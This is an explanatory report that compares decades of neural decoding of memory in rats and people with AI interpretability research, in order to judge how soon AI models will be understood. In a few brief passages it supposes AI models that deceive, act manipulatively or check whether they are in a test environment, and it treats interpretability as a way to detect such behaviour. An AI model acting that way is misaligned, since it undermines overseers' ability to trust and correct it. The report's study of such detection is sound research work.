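# What decades of neural decoding of memory suggest about interpretability timelines

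## The argument from brains to AI models

Neural decoding means inferring from brain activity what an animal or person perceives, intends or remembers. It is part of an effort, more than a century old, to find, read and change the physical traces that memories leave. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models, and mainly the attempt to identify the internal mechanisms behind their behaviour. It is a much younger field, whose early era Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, dates to 2014–2020 in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Brains and AI models are both large networks of connected units, and nobody set the connections of either by hand. People have therefore looked to the history of neuroscience for hints about how quickly and how completely researchers will come to understand AI, though they disagree about whether that history is encouraging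 or grim.

### Neurons, weights and memories

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and sends out a brief electrical pulse, or spike, when those signals push it past a threshold. The signal crosses to the next neuron at a synapse, a junction that can be strong or weak and can excite or inhibit the receiving cell. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Experience changes the strength of synapses, and neuroscientists mostly look there for the engram, the lasting physical change that stores a particular memory.

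An artificial neural network keeps the outline of this arrangement and drops most of the biology. Real neurons have rich chemical exchanges and distinct working parts, as *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out, whereas an artificial neuron only multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total. In symbols,

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

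where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and f is the fixed function. A common choice of f keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs 1 and 0.5, weights 2 and −3, and b = 0, the total is 0.5 and so is the output. Training adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the network does its task well, and after that they normally stay put. The outputs, or activations, differ with every input.

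Weights correspond loosely to the strengths of synapses, and activations to the firing of neurons. A fact that a language model learned in training, such as the capital of France, is always stored in the weights but affects the activations only when the text makes it relevant. Memories in brains also take two forms, a lasting change in the tissue and a temporary pattern of activity when the animal recalls something.

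Researchers decode memories from transient patterns of brain activity. They record activity over many trials in which they know what the subject is seeing or recalling, fit a statistical classifier that links patterns to contents, and test it on new recordings. The AI counterpart is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a variable from a model's activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes probing as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established method for analyzing brain scans. In both cases, a successful classifier shows that the information is present in the activity, but the brain or model may not use it.

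### Five levels of success

"Understanding" a memory or a model can mean several things, and neuroscience has done far better at some of them than at others. This report separates them into five levels.

1. Locating means finding which part of a system holds something. Researchers have found single neurons in people that respond to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston, to drawings of her and to her name. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a close counterpart in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 podcast interview: an artificial neuron, in an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, that fires for pictures of Spider-Man and also for the written word.

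2. Decoding means inferring content from activity. Researchers can work out where a rat is from its place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular location. In AI, DeepMind researchers identified human chess concepts inside the game-playing program AlphaZero and traced when each one appeared during training, an example that Quintin Pope gives in *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* (2021).

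3. Controlling means changing what the system does by intervening on its insides. Experimenters have reversibly disabled a learned fear in mice. Anthropic turned up one internal feature of its model Claude and produced "Golden Gate Claude", which, as Amodei recounts, brought up the Golden Gate Bridge even in unrelated conversations.

4. Reading from structure means working out what a system stores or computes from its connections, without watching it run. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) credits wiring diagrams of the fruit fly with helping to explain the ring-shaped circuit that the insect uses to navigate. In AI, Olah's colleagues worked out from the weights how an image model detects curves, then wrote replacement weights by hand and spliced them into the model. Neither case is pure, because both groups also relied on recorded activity to learn what individual neurons respond to.

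5. A complete account covers the whole chain from input to behaviour, with no important gaps, and holds up in new conditions. Nobody has one for any brain. The nearest cases concern single functions, such as holding the eyes steady, which neuroscientists explain by a particular network of mutually connected neurons, an example from The Transmitter's *Trading places*. The nearest AI case may be a retrained version of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), calls it the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands.

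The levels need not be reached in order. A surgeon can change a patient's mood with an electrode without knowing what the surrounding neurons encode, and a good decoder does not let anyone alter what it reads.

When AI will be understood therefore depends on which level of understanding is meant. Amodei bets that within 5–10 years interpretability will be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, and Anthropic's own goal is to detect most model problems by 2027. Good decoding might be enough for that. Eric Ho, the founder of the interpretability company Goodfire, predicts in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that people will "fully decode" neural networks by 2028. Despite the word "decode", this is closer to a claim about complete accounts. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, estimates that researchers understand less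 than 0.01% of the top models' inner workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. One could accept Hilton's figure and still agree with Amodei, since a test can catch most deception without explaining how the model writes verse. Olah described a similar scale in the 80,000 Hours interview, from understanding everything in a powerful model, to understanding one slice, such as whether the model is being manipulative, to catching problems with some probability.

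### Why artificial networks should be easier

Neuroscientists spend much of their effort just getting data. In the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah lists six advantages that people who study artificial networks have, and urges them to exploit these as ruthlessly as they can.

The first is complete recording. A researcher can log the response of every neuron in an AI model to millions of images, without noise, and return later to find the same neurons unchanged. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* reported in late 2024 that recording nearly every neuron individually in a brain was possible only in the tiny worm *C. elegans* and the zebrafish; the best figure for mice was about a million neurons at once, out of roughly 70 million. *Reverse engineering neural networks from many partial recordings* (2019) tested partial recording on simple artificial networks that stood in for a brain.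 Recording a small fixed subset of units was not enough to reverse-engineer what the network did, even on a low-dimensional task.

A connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which, does not by itself show whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. In an artificial network, the weights specify all of this and are stored in a file. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled computer program, which contains all the instructions but not in a form written for people to read.

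The third advantage is weight-tying, which reduces the number of distinct neurons to study. In image models, many neurons share the same weights, so a curve detector, for example, repeats at every position in the picture. Olah compares about 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human cortex with about 1,000 distinct neurons in all of early vision in InceptionV1. A small team can examine a thousand neurons one by one. Language models also reuse their weights at each position in a text, but large ones still have hundreds of thousands of distinct neurons or more, so this advantage has shrunk as the field has moved from images to text.

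The fourth advantage is that researchers can separate cause from correlation. An artificial neuron that fires at photographs of dogs might be responding to the head, an ear, the fur or something in the background. To find out which, a researcher can start from random noise, compute how changing each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, adjust all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeat. The features in the final picture are there because they made the neuron fire more, so a lone eye, for example, suggests that the neuron detects eyes rather than whole heads. The procedure also needs constraints to keep the picture from turning into noise, and the choice of constraints affects the result. Neuroscientists have imitated this procedure by optimising images against an artificial model of a biological neuron, but some features of those images may excite only the model.

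The fifth advantage is that artificial networks are easier to edit. Anyone with the weights can set any neuron to any value or rewrite a single connection. Neuroscientists can do some of this with optogenetics, which uses light to switch neurons on or off. Olah's examples include an image generator that stopped drawing trees after researchers switched off certain neurons, and a game-playing agent that they made unable to detect one kind of enemy while its other skills stayed intact.

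The last advantage is that everyone can study the same network. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron soon loses access to it, because probes come out, animals die and neurons change. Any researcher can inspect unit 4c:447 of InceptionV1 and find the car detector that Olah's group found there. Researchers were able to keep studying that model for years. Companies now replace their leading language models within months, and where they keep the weights private, outsiders lose this advantage and most of the others.

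No animal has human language, so language researchers have never had a species to experiment on. One of them, writing in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), welcomes language models as a "fully penetrable" substitute. But some differences favour brains. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, neurons with similar jobs often sit together in the cortex, which makes them easier to locate, and artificial networks seem to have a denser, more tangled code than brains do. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting concepts share neurons. Cammarata, who helped make the case for superposition, now argues that researchers misread the evidence. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in one modern language model have a single main job (counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately). Chris Potts of Stanford University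 considers this little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports. If Cammarata is right, one of the few reasons to think brains are easier to interpret no longer holds.

### Pope's alien machines

Pope instead asks readers to imagine that an alien hands over a collection of AI agents, some about as clever as a rat and others about as clever as a person. Researchers have a few decades to study them, using only the technology and statistics of the 1960s. Signals run both forwards and backwards through the agents. Each agent learned from its own data, which is now lost, and nobody can pause, copy or rerun the agents. The only way to see inside one is to open the hardware and insert at most ten electrodes, each so large that it averages over all the circuits around it.

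Few people would expect such a project to find the machines' reward signal in much the same place in every machine and steer their behaviour by running a current through it. James Olds and Peter Milner did this with rats in 1953, and Robert Heath showed similar results in humans in 1963. Pope adds later work: disabling fear responses in mice, relieving some cases of treatment-resistant depression, roughly reconstructing images from brain activity, and detecting lies from brain scans.

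He offers four explanations for why brain research looked so good compared with AI interpretability in 2021. Larger networks may be easier to interpret. Brains may be easier to interpret than artificial networks of the same size, because sparse wiring and the energy demands of neural activity keep their computations compact. The brain results may be less impressive than they seem. Finally, neuroscientists may have put in more effort and been more determined to understand their subject. He argues that evolution produced fairly legible brains without selecting for legibility, so engineers who aim for it should be able to build AI that is both capable and easier to understand.

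His brain examples all fall in the lower part of the scale. Reward stimulation locates a signal and controls behaviour through it. The work on fear and depression is control, and image reconstruction and lie detection are decoding. None involves reading anything from structure, and none explains the mechanism. Reward stimulation requires very little understanding, because the rat shows when the electrode is in the right place by returning for more stimulation. Rats also share a body plan, so once an experimenter had found the spot in one animal, it was in roughly the same place in the next.

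Pope says that publication bias, cherry-picking and overselling doubtless make brain results look better than they are, and he does not believe the highest figures for lie detection. Even the accuracy of about 75% that he takes from more pessimistic studies would produce mostly false alarms when lies are rare. If one statement in a hundred is a lie, and a detector is right 75% of the time on lies and truths alike, about 97% of the statements it flags are true. Pope still argues that, even after a discount for hype, brain results would look much worse if brains were as hard to interpret as AI models. That argument depended on how little AI researchers could show at the time, and the puzzle he set out to explain has since largely gone. By 2025 Amodei could point to more than 30 million features that Anthropic had found in a single commercial model, and to the bridge experiment, a far more specific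 intervention than passing a current through a patch of brain.

His conclusion is also about what engineers could build, so it offers little evidence about how soon anyone will understand the models that companies are training now. A narrower lesson does carry over. Crude tools and almost no theory were enough for useful locating and controlling in brains, so AI researchers need not have a complete account to reach those levels either.

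### Brains as the reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases that resemble the current one in the ways that matter. Forecasters use it to correct for the optimism of people inside a project, by looking at how long similar efforts took and how often they failed.

The pessimistic view is that brains are the best reference class for large AI models, and brains remain mostly unexplained after decades of study. *The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay from 2022, argues this at length on the basis of computational irreducibility. Astronomers can predict where the Earth will be in a million years without calculating every moment in between, but the only way to learn the later state of an irreducible system is to let it run. The essay claims that living systems are often irreducible and that very advanced AI plausibly will be too, so a fine-grained causal understanding of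 such AI may take an unrealistic amount of time and computing power.

The essay cites the Human Brain Project as a warning. This $1.6 billion European programme set out to simulate the brain from the bottom up. A year in, almost a thousand neuroscientists were boycotting it, and the essay counts it as a failure. In response to the objection that researchers have far better access to AI models than to brains, the essay argues that this access would speed up progress only moderately because it does nothing about irreducibility.

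The Human Brain Project is a weaker precedent than it looks. Peter Dayan, a neuroscientist quoted in the essay, called its goal "radically premature", which leaves open whether it could be achieved later. The project also aimed to build a simulation that would predict what a brain does, and never succeeded. AI researchers already have the equivalent, because anyone with a model's weights can run the model. They still can't explain how it works, which suggests that simulating a system and explaining it are quite separate jobs.

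Irreducibility is also a much bigger obstacle to predicting a system's exact behavior than to learning coarser facts about it. A commenter on the essay observed that nobody can predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, but a person who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might learn that a model is checking whether it is still in a test environment, even if they can't predict everything it will do. The essayist agreed that detailed prediction requires running the system, but said they were "not completely pessimistic" about coarser facts.

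Olah has argued in the opposite direction, from AI models to brains. By one attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), he told a neuroscience conference that year that language models are easier to study than brains, so people who cannot figure out the models probably cannot figure out brains either. This reasoning does not work in reverse, because slow progress on a harder problem does not show that an easier one is unsolvable. A pessimist who argues from unexplained brains to unexplainable AI also has to claim that poor access to the brain was not what held neuroscience back.

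Some evidence supports that addition. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) notes that neuroscientists often explain gaps in their accounts by citing something they could not measure, such as input from an unrecorded brain region. Researchers can measure every part of an artificial network, yet they can still struggle to find a satisfying mechanism. She concludes that recording technology "was never the only bottleneck" and that the tools of analysis may be lacking too. The Transmitter also cites a mathematical result that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed for a comprehensive understanding of a network's circuits grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A network of just 300 neurons has about 10⁹⁰ different subsets that a researcher could silence. Real networks may be much easier to understand than the worst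 case, and nobody needs to silence every subset to train a probe or find a feature. Locating, decoding and controlling depend heavily on measurement and intervention, which are easy in AI models. But a complete account has to compress billions of weights into something a person can follow, and the slow progress of neuroscience is still a reason for caution about how soon that will happen.

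## Recording studies: reading places and memories from neural activity

Neuroscientists have had their clearest success at decoding with rats in small boxes and mazes. Many of the neurons in a rat's hippocampus, a brain structure essential for forming new memories of events, are place cells. A camera can track the rat, so experimenters can check a decoder's output against the rat's actual position at every moment. Memories are harder to decode because experimenters can't directly observe what a person or a rat is recalling.

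### Place cells and the population vector

The first evidence for place cells was thin. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971), in *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, recorded 76 neurons in 23 rats while the animals walked, ate, slept and sniffed at things on a platform of 24 by 36 cm. Eight of the neurons fired only, or most strongly, when the rat was in a particular part of the platform and facing a particular way. Another 21 followed the rat's movements, 14 its arousal or attention, and two its expectations. The experimenters could not interpret the activity of the other 31. Even the clearest of the eight fired only when the rat faced certain directions while a hand held it lightly by the shoulder, and it stopped responding when the lights went off. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky proposed, based on these eight neurons, that the hippocampus supplies the rest of the brain with a map of space. Later work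 supported the idea, and O'Keefe shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2014.

Researchers had found neurons whose firing depended on a rat's location, but they could not yet work out the location from the firing. A single place cell can only distinguish one spot from everywhere else, and it does so unreliably because it sometimes stays quiet when the rat is in that spot. Decoding a position takes many cells and a rule for combining them.

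Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, found such a rule in the motor cortex, which helps to control movement. They trained rhesus monkeys to reach from a central button to one of eight others placed around it in three dimensions, and studied 282 neurons that changed their activity when the arm moved. For 224 of them, a simple formula described how the firing rate d depended on the direction of the reach:

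d = b + k cos θ.

Here b is the neuron's baseline rate, k is how strongly direction affects the rate, and θ is the angle between the reach and the neuron's preferred direction, where it fires most. A cosine falls off slowly near its peak, so a reach 30 degrees to any side of the preferred direction still produces 87% of the maximum increase. One neuron's rate therefore narrows down the direction very little.

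To combine them, Georgopoulos and his co-authors drew an arrow for each neuron along its preferred direction, with a length equal to d − b, and reversed the arrow if the neuron was firing below its baseline. Then they added up the arrows. If one neuron prefers right, another prefers up, and both fire equally far above baseline, the sum points diagonally up and to the right. The sum over all 224 neurons is the population vector. On average it missed the true direction by 15.8 degrees, compared with 90 for a random guess. With only 12 randomly chosen neurons, the error was about 30 degrees. In related experiments, monkeys had to hold back a reach for up to three seconds. The population vector already pointed in the coming direction while they waited, so researchers could read the planned direction before the monkey moved.

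The experimenters had recorded these neurons one at a time and later combined the recordings as if all the neurons had fired during the same reach. This method is reasonable for a movement that a monkey repeats many times, but it can't work for events that happen only once, as most remembered events do.

### Working out where a rat is

In 1993 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton used 12 four-wire electrodes per animal to record between 73 and 148 hippocampal neurons at once in each of three rats. The rats were looking for chocolate pellets in a box about 60 cm square. Wilson and McNaughton calculated each neuron's average firing rate at every spot in the box. They then estimated where the rat was during each second by finding the spot whose averages best matched the neurons' activity. After they subtracted about 5 cm for the inaccuracy of the tracking system, their estimates were off by about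 5 cm in two of the rats and 2 cm in the third, which had the most recorded neurons. They extrapolated that an accuracy of 1 cm would require about 130 neurons with a full second of activity, or about 380 with a tenth of a second.

Next they removed a partition, giving the rats access to a second box they had never visited. Position estimates there were poor at first but improved within about ten minutes, as more neurons acquired stable place fields (the areas in which place cells fire). The recordings thus tracked a memory of the new box as it formed, while the map of the familiar box barely changed.

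Zhang, Ginzburg and colleagues (1998), in *Interpreting Neuronal Population Activity by Reconstruction*, compared several decoding methods on rats running around narrow tracks. The most accurate ones used Bayes' rule, which turns the question "how likely is this activity if the rat is here?" into "how likely is the rat to be here, given this activity?" Their basic formula is

P(x|n) ∝ P(x) ∏ fᵢ(x)^nᵢ exp(−τ Σ fᵢ(x)).

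The left side is the probability that the rat is at position x, given the numbers of spikes n that the recorded cells fired during a short window. P(x) is the probability that the rat is at x before looking at any spikes, which the researchers estimate from how often it visits each place. fᵢ(x) is the average firing rate of cell i at x, nᵢ is the number of spikes it fired in the window, and τ is the length of the window in seconds. The signs ∏ and Σ mean multiplying and adding over all cells. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after computing the right side for every position, the researchers divide each value by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1.

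The formula assumes that each cell fires at random around its average rate, as in a Poisson process, which makes the probability of nᵢ spikes equal to (τfᵢ)^nᵢ exp(−τfᵢ)/nᵢ!. It also assumes that the cells fire independently of one another at any given position, so their probabilities can be multiplied. The factors τ^nᵢ and nᵢ! are the same for every position, so they drop out of the formula.

Suppose there are only two places, A and B, that the rat visits equally often, and the window is half a second. Cell 1 fires at 10 spikes per second in A and 2 in B. Cell 2 fires at 2 per second in A and 8 in B. During the window, cell 1 fires three spikes and cell 2 fires one. Then

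- for A: 10³ × 2¹ × exp(−0.5 × 12) = 2,000 × 0.00248 ≈ 4.96
- for B: 2³ × 8¹ × exp(−0.5 × 10) = 64 × 0.00674 ≈ 0.43

The odds are about 11.5 to 1 in favour of A, a probability of 0.92. The absence of spikes is also evidence. If neither cell had fired, only the exponential terms would differ, and B would be more likely, with a probability of 0.73, because the two cells together fire less there.

Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on data that they had not used to compute the firing rates. They also calculated a theoretical minimum, an error that no unbiased method could beat with those cells. These are the average errors for their two rats, converted to centimetres:

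| Method | Rat 1 | Rat 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Population vector | 31 | 20 |
| Matching against average rates, much as in 1993 | 26 | 16 |
| Bayesian, one window at a time | 19 | 6 |
| Bayesian, also using the previous position | 7 | 4 |
| Theoretical minimum | 3 | 2 |

The population vector did badly because it averages positions. If two cells with fields on opposite sides of the track are active, the average lies in the middle of the maze, where the rat cannot go. The largest gain for the first rat came from adding the constraint that a rat cannot jump across the maze from one moment to the next, which does not depend on neural activity. With this constraint, the errors came close to the tracking system's own margin of error, roughly 5 cm.

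The two assumptions behind the formula are not strictly true. Place cells fire in bursts rather than as a Poisson process, and cells with overlapping fields do not fire independently. The decoder still worked well, which shows that a decoder can read a variable almost as accurately as the data allow even when its model of the neurons is wrong. A decoder's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its builders understand the mechanism.

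### Replay during sleep

Even the best decoder made sudden errors, mostly when the rat stood still. Many of these happened because the decoder had fewer spikes to work from, but Zhang and colleagues suspected that others reflected real hippocampal activity unrelated to the rat's current position.

Wilson and McNaughton (1994) had already found evidence for such activity. They recorded 49, 74 and 69 cells in three rats while the animals slept, ran, and slept again. Two place cells whose fields overlap fire together whenever the rat runs through the shared area. These pairs fired together more in the sleep after the run than in the sleep before it. Pairs that were active on the run but had separate fields showed no such increase. The effect was strongest during ripples, short bursts in which many hippocampal cells fire together. Wilson and McNaughton suggested that the hippocampus replays recent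 experience during sleep and so gradually transfers it to the neocortex, the brain's outer layer.

The effect faded with a time constant of about 12 minutes, but this figure is rough because each rat's curve was fitted to only three points. Pairwise correlations also leave out the order of events. Louie and Wilson (2001), in *Temporally structured replay of awake hippocampal ensemble activity*, examined order during REM sleep, when people have most of their vivid dreams. They found sequences of activity that matched tens of seconds to minutes of earlier waking behaviour and ran at about the original speed.

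Replay is probably the closest that recording has come to reading a memory from an animal. A sleeping rat is not in the maze, so researchers can't check what a decoder finds against a position tracked by camera. They rely instead on comparisons, such as between sleep before and after the run. These show that the activity carries a trace of the run, but not whether the rat experiences anything or needs the replay to remember.

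### The growth in recording

Researchers took 22 years to get from finding eight place cells in 23 rats to accurately reading one rat's position, and for much of that time they were limited by how many neurons they could record at once. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* traces the earliest simultaneous recording to 1929, in a frog nerve. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) dates the first systematic efforts to record many neurons to the 1980s, and estimates that the number recorded with electrodes doubled every 7.4 years over five decades. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 25 years. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* fitted only recordings made after 1990 and found faster growth, with a doubling every 5.2 years for electrodes and every 1.6 years for imaging, in which a microscope films neurons that light up when they are active.

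The two counts are not equivalent. Imaging covers far more cells, but it usually tracks slow changes in calcium, which blurs the timing of individual spikes. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* predicts that, if both trends continue, electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons will be commonplace in 2035 and imaging will reach 10 million. After another five years at the same pace, imaging would cover a whole mouse brain. That is near the optimistic end of the range in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021), which put recordings of every neuron in a mouse between two decades and a century away.

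Decoding improves much more slowly than these counts. In theory, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of neurons, and Zhang and colleagues found that this held well for earlier motor cortex data with up to 475 cells. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many neurons, or about ten years of progress at the rate electrode counts have grown since 1990. Models that predict neural activity show a similar pattern. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* reports that each doubling of the number of recorded neurons improves these models by only about the same amount.

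More data can also give researchers more to explain. Rockefeller University's *New microscopy technique reveals activity of one million neurons* describes how Alipasha Vaziri's laboratory filmed about a million neurons across a mouse's cortex almost simultaneously. About half of the variation in the activity fell along just 16 dimensions, all related to the mouse's behaviour. The rest spread over more and more dimensions as the researchers included more neurons. In Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, Vaziri says "We still don't know" what the mouse uses this remaining activity for, though he is confident that it is more than noise.

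### Decoding human memories

Surgeons rarely have a reason to put electrodes into a human brain, so most work on people uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). An fMRI scanner tracks blood oxygen, which rises after neurons become active. It measures this in small cubes of tissue (voxels) that each contain many thousands of neurons.

Chadwick, Hassabis and colleagues (2010), in *Decoding Individual Episodic Memory Traces in the Human Hippocampus*, used it to tell apart memories of specific events. (Hassabis co-founded the AI company DeepMind that year.) According to *Decoding information in the human hippocampus*, ten people watched three short film clips of everyday events and practised until they could recall each clip vividly and consistently. In the scanner, they closed their eyes and recalled one clip at a time, many times over. A classifier trained on some of these recalls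 identified the clip in the others significantly more often than the 33% expected from guessing. *Assessing hippocampal functional reserve in temporal lobe epilepsy*, which used the same method with patients, notes that results were above chance in all three regions tested in the 2010 study's healthy volunteers, including those outside the hippocampus.

When chance is one in three, a classifier that was right only 45% of the time could still be "significantly better than chance". Its output is also limited to the memories it was trained on. If a volunteer had thought about a childhood holiday instead, the output would still have been one of the three clips. Training also requires a lot of work from the volunteers. In a follow-up, *Decoding overlapping memories in the medial temporal lobes using high-resolution fMRI*, 15 people watched each of four clips 12 times, practised recalling it after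 every viewing, and then recalled each one another 20 times in the scanner to give the classifier enough examples. These studies did not come close to reading an unknown memory from someone who has not cooperated.

Electrodes improve the signal but don't remove these limits. Some people with severe epilepsy have electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* covers 24 such patients, with about 30 recorded neurons each, who saw a picture and later had to recognise it. The decoder had to work out which of five categories the picture belonged to. In the published version (2025), its score is a correlation coefficient that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The average scores for the five categories ranged from 0.29 to 0.47 when patients first saw the picture and from 0.36 to 0.50 when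 they recognised it. These are solid results from about 30 neurons, but a picture's category is much less specific than a memory of an event.

Decoders of language have come further. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin reconstructed the gist of stories from fMRI scans of people listening to them, and to some extent the gist of stories that people only imagined telling. The output paraphrased the story and got many individual words wrong. Each participant first spent about 16 hours in the scanner, and a decoder trained on other people's scans performed barely above chance. *Decoding Mandarin Action Verbs from EEG Using a Dual-LSTM Network* (2026) calls this line of work pioneering and attributes its success to modern language models' ability to use context.

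d’Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, relied on scale instead. They pooled recordings from 723 people who read or listened to five million words in three languages, using sensors outside the skull that detect the brain's electrical activity (EEG) or magnetic fields (MEG). Their system could decode words that were absent from its training data, which loosens the restriction to trained alternatives, and it kept improving as they added data. But the participants were hearing or reading the words at the time. They were not remembering them.

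Some of what a reader might credit to the brain signal in such systems comes from the language model. In the Bayesian formula, the model supplies P(x), the probability of each answer before considering the evidence. If the rat in the worked example had initially been 20 times more likely to be in B than in A, B would still have been the better guess, even though the spikes favored A by 11.5 to 1. A strong language model likewise turns weak evidence into a fluent sentence, and the fluency comes from the model. *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) is designed around this. It first extracts a few key meanings from EEG, on the grounds that the signal is too noisy to specify a whole sentence, and then reconstructs the sentence around them.

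Between 2010 and 2025, decoders of human memory went from choosing among three film clips to choosing among five categories of picture. Decoders of perceived language improved much more over a similar period, helped by better AI and by correct labels being easier to get. When someone listens to an audiobook, researchers know what the person is hearing at every second. To label a recollection, researchers must have people rehearse a known memory in advance and trust them to recall it on cue.

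### Mixed selectivity

Place cells are unusually easy to describe. Many neurons elsewhere in the brain respond to combinations of factors, a property neuroscientists call mixed selectivity, and a word or two can't describe what they do.

Neurons that respond to combinations have a practical use. Suppose a monkey must respond when a picture (0 or 1) differs from a rule (0 or 1). One neuron, r₁, fires for picture 1, and another, r₂, fires for rule 1. No weighted sum of r₁ and r₂ with a threshold can pick out the two cases in which picture and rule differ. With a third neuron, r₃, that fires only when both are 1, the sum r₁ + r₂ − 2r₃ is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The third neuron makes the task easy for the next cells, but an experimenter who tested it with pictures alone would find it baffling, because its response to picture 1 changes with the rule.

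Mattia Rigotti and colleagues published the standard demonstration in 2013, using recordings from the prefrontal cortex. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that the task variables remained decodable from the population even after Rigotti's team excluded every neuron that was individually selective for them. A search for neurons with clear preferences would have missed that information. Some of the 31 neurons that O'Keefe and Dostrovsky could not interpret may also have carried information without a clear preference, but this can no longer be checked.

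AI researchers ran into the same problem. Hu and colleagues describe early work on image models that looked for units with a recognisable preference, followed by evidence that a unit's selectivity is sometimes a poor guide to how much the model's performance depends on that unit. Mixed selectivity is not quite the same as superposition. A network could mix variables because the combinations are useful, or because it has too few neurons to represent each variable separately. Full access to the activations does not remove the difficulty in either case, but it does let researchers look for patterns across the whole population from the start, which neuroscientists could not do until they had recorded enough cells at once.

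### Representational drift

A decoder also goes out of date, because the place cells that respond to a given location change over time even when the location stays the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. In a study published in 2013, Yaniv Ziv and colleagues used miniature microscopes to record place cells in mice for weeks as the animals returned to a familiar environment. A different subset of cells coded for the environment each day, and any two days' subsets shared only about 15–25% of their cells. The cells that did reappear kept the same place fields, and they were enough to decode the animal's position even weeks later.

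Drift may begin within minutes. When Zhang and colleagues trained their decoder on a single three-minute stretch of data, its errors tended to grow with time before or after that stretch. They could not say how much of this was neural. The rats slowed down as the session went on, one of them from 9.0 to 5.9 cm per second, and place cells fire at different rates at different speeds, so some apparent drift may be a change in the animal's behavior.

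In The Transmitter's *What makes memories last*, eight memory researchers answer questions about how memories can last despite drift. All of them consider drift real, but they disagree about its purpose. It might be an unavoidable result of brains constantly replacing proteins and synapses, or it might help animals update old memories and link them to new ones. Any explanation also has to fit the evidence that experimenters can bring back a memory by activating engram cells, which were active during learning days or weeks earlier. Part of the dispute is about definitions because, according to the article's author, molecular and systems neuroscientists mean different things by words as basic as "storage".

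As a result, a decoder's calibration goes out of date, and researchers have to collect new examples or find the part of the code that remains stable. This is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to identify the neurons that hold a memory, because those neurons could be different next month.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Scans and probes can produce false positives, but even when a decoder is accurate and its result is real, the brain or model may not use the information.

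A variable can be decoded from a network that doesn't use it. Suppose a network has two units, the first carrying the variable s and the second carrying t, and its output depends only on the first. A classifier given both units can decode t perfectly, even though t has no effect on the output. In real networks, an unused variable can be spread across thousands of units, where nobody would spot the problem by looking.

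Brains seem to contain a lot of information that researchers can decode but the brain itself may not use. Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorised the object. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simple neural network could carry out every method they tested for decoding place cells, including the Bayesian ones. A brain could therefore read its own place cells in these ways, but they did not show that any brain does.

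The same gap appeared in language models. Hu and colleagues cite one group that found in 2021 that models encode linguistic properties even when their training task does not require them. Another group found that year that a probe's accuracy on a property does not reliably indicate how much the model's behaviour depends on that property. A probe with 99% accuracy could be detecting something the model ignores, while one with 70% accuracy could have found part of the variable that drives the answer.

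### What complete recording changes

A place-cell decoder and an AI probe are closer relatives than they look. Taking logarithms of the Bayesian formula for two places gives

log odds = log(P(A)/P(B)) + Σ nᵢ log(fᵢ(A)/fᵢ(B)) − τ Σ (fᵢ(A) − fᵢ(B)).

The firing rates are fixed, so the right-hand side is a constant plus each spike count times a fixed weight. In the worked example, the constant is −1 and the weights are 1.61 for cell 1 and −1.39 for cell 2. Three spikes from cell 1 and one from cell 2 therefore give 2.44, the logarithm of 11.5. The most common kind of probe has the same form, with activations in place of spike counts: log odds = c + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …, where the researcher fits c and the weights to examples with known labels.

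The mathematics is similar in both fields, so the difference in speed comes from the data. Neuroscientists spent decades learning to record 100 neurons at once, and at recent rates they need another ten years to halve a decoder's error. An AI researcher with the model's weights has complete, noise-free recordings from the start and can run a hundred thousand labelled examples overnight. A probe also works on every copy of the model, whereas a decoder fitted to one person's brain is of little use for another's. The two decades between the discovery of place cells and an accurate decoder are therefore a poor guide to how long decoding takes in AI, where probes worked early.

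AI models undergo a similar drift, but only when a company trains them further or replaces them. A probe that was accurate on the old model may then be less accurate or measure something slightly different, so somebody has to test it again and perhaps refit it. This has to be repeated with each new version, but it is much less work than another 16 hours in a scanner.

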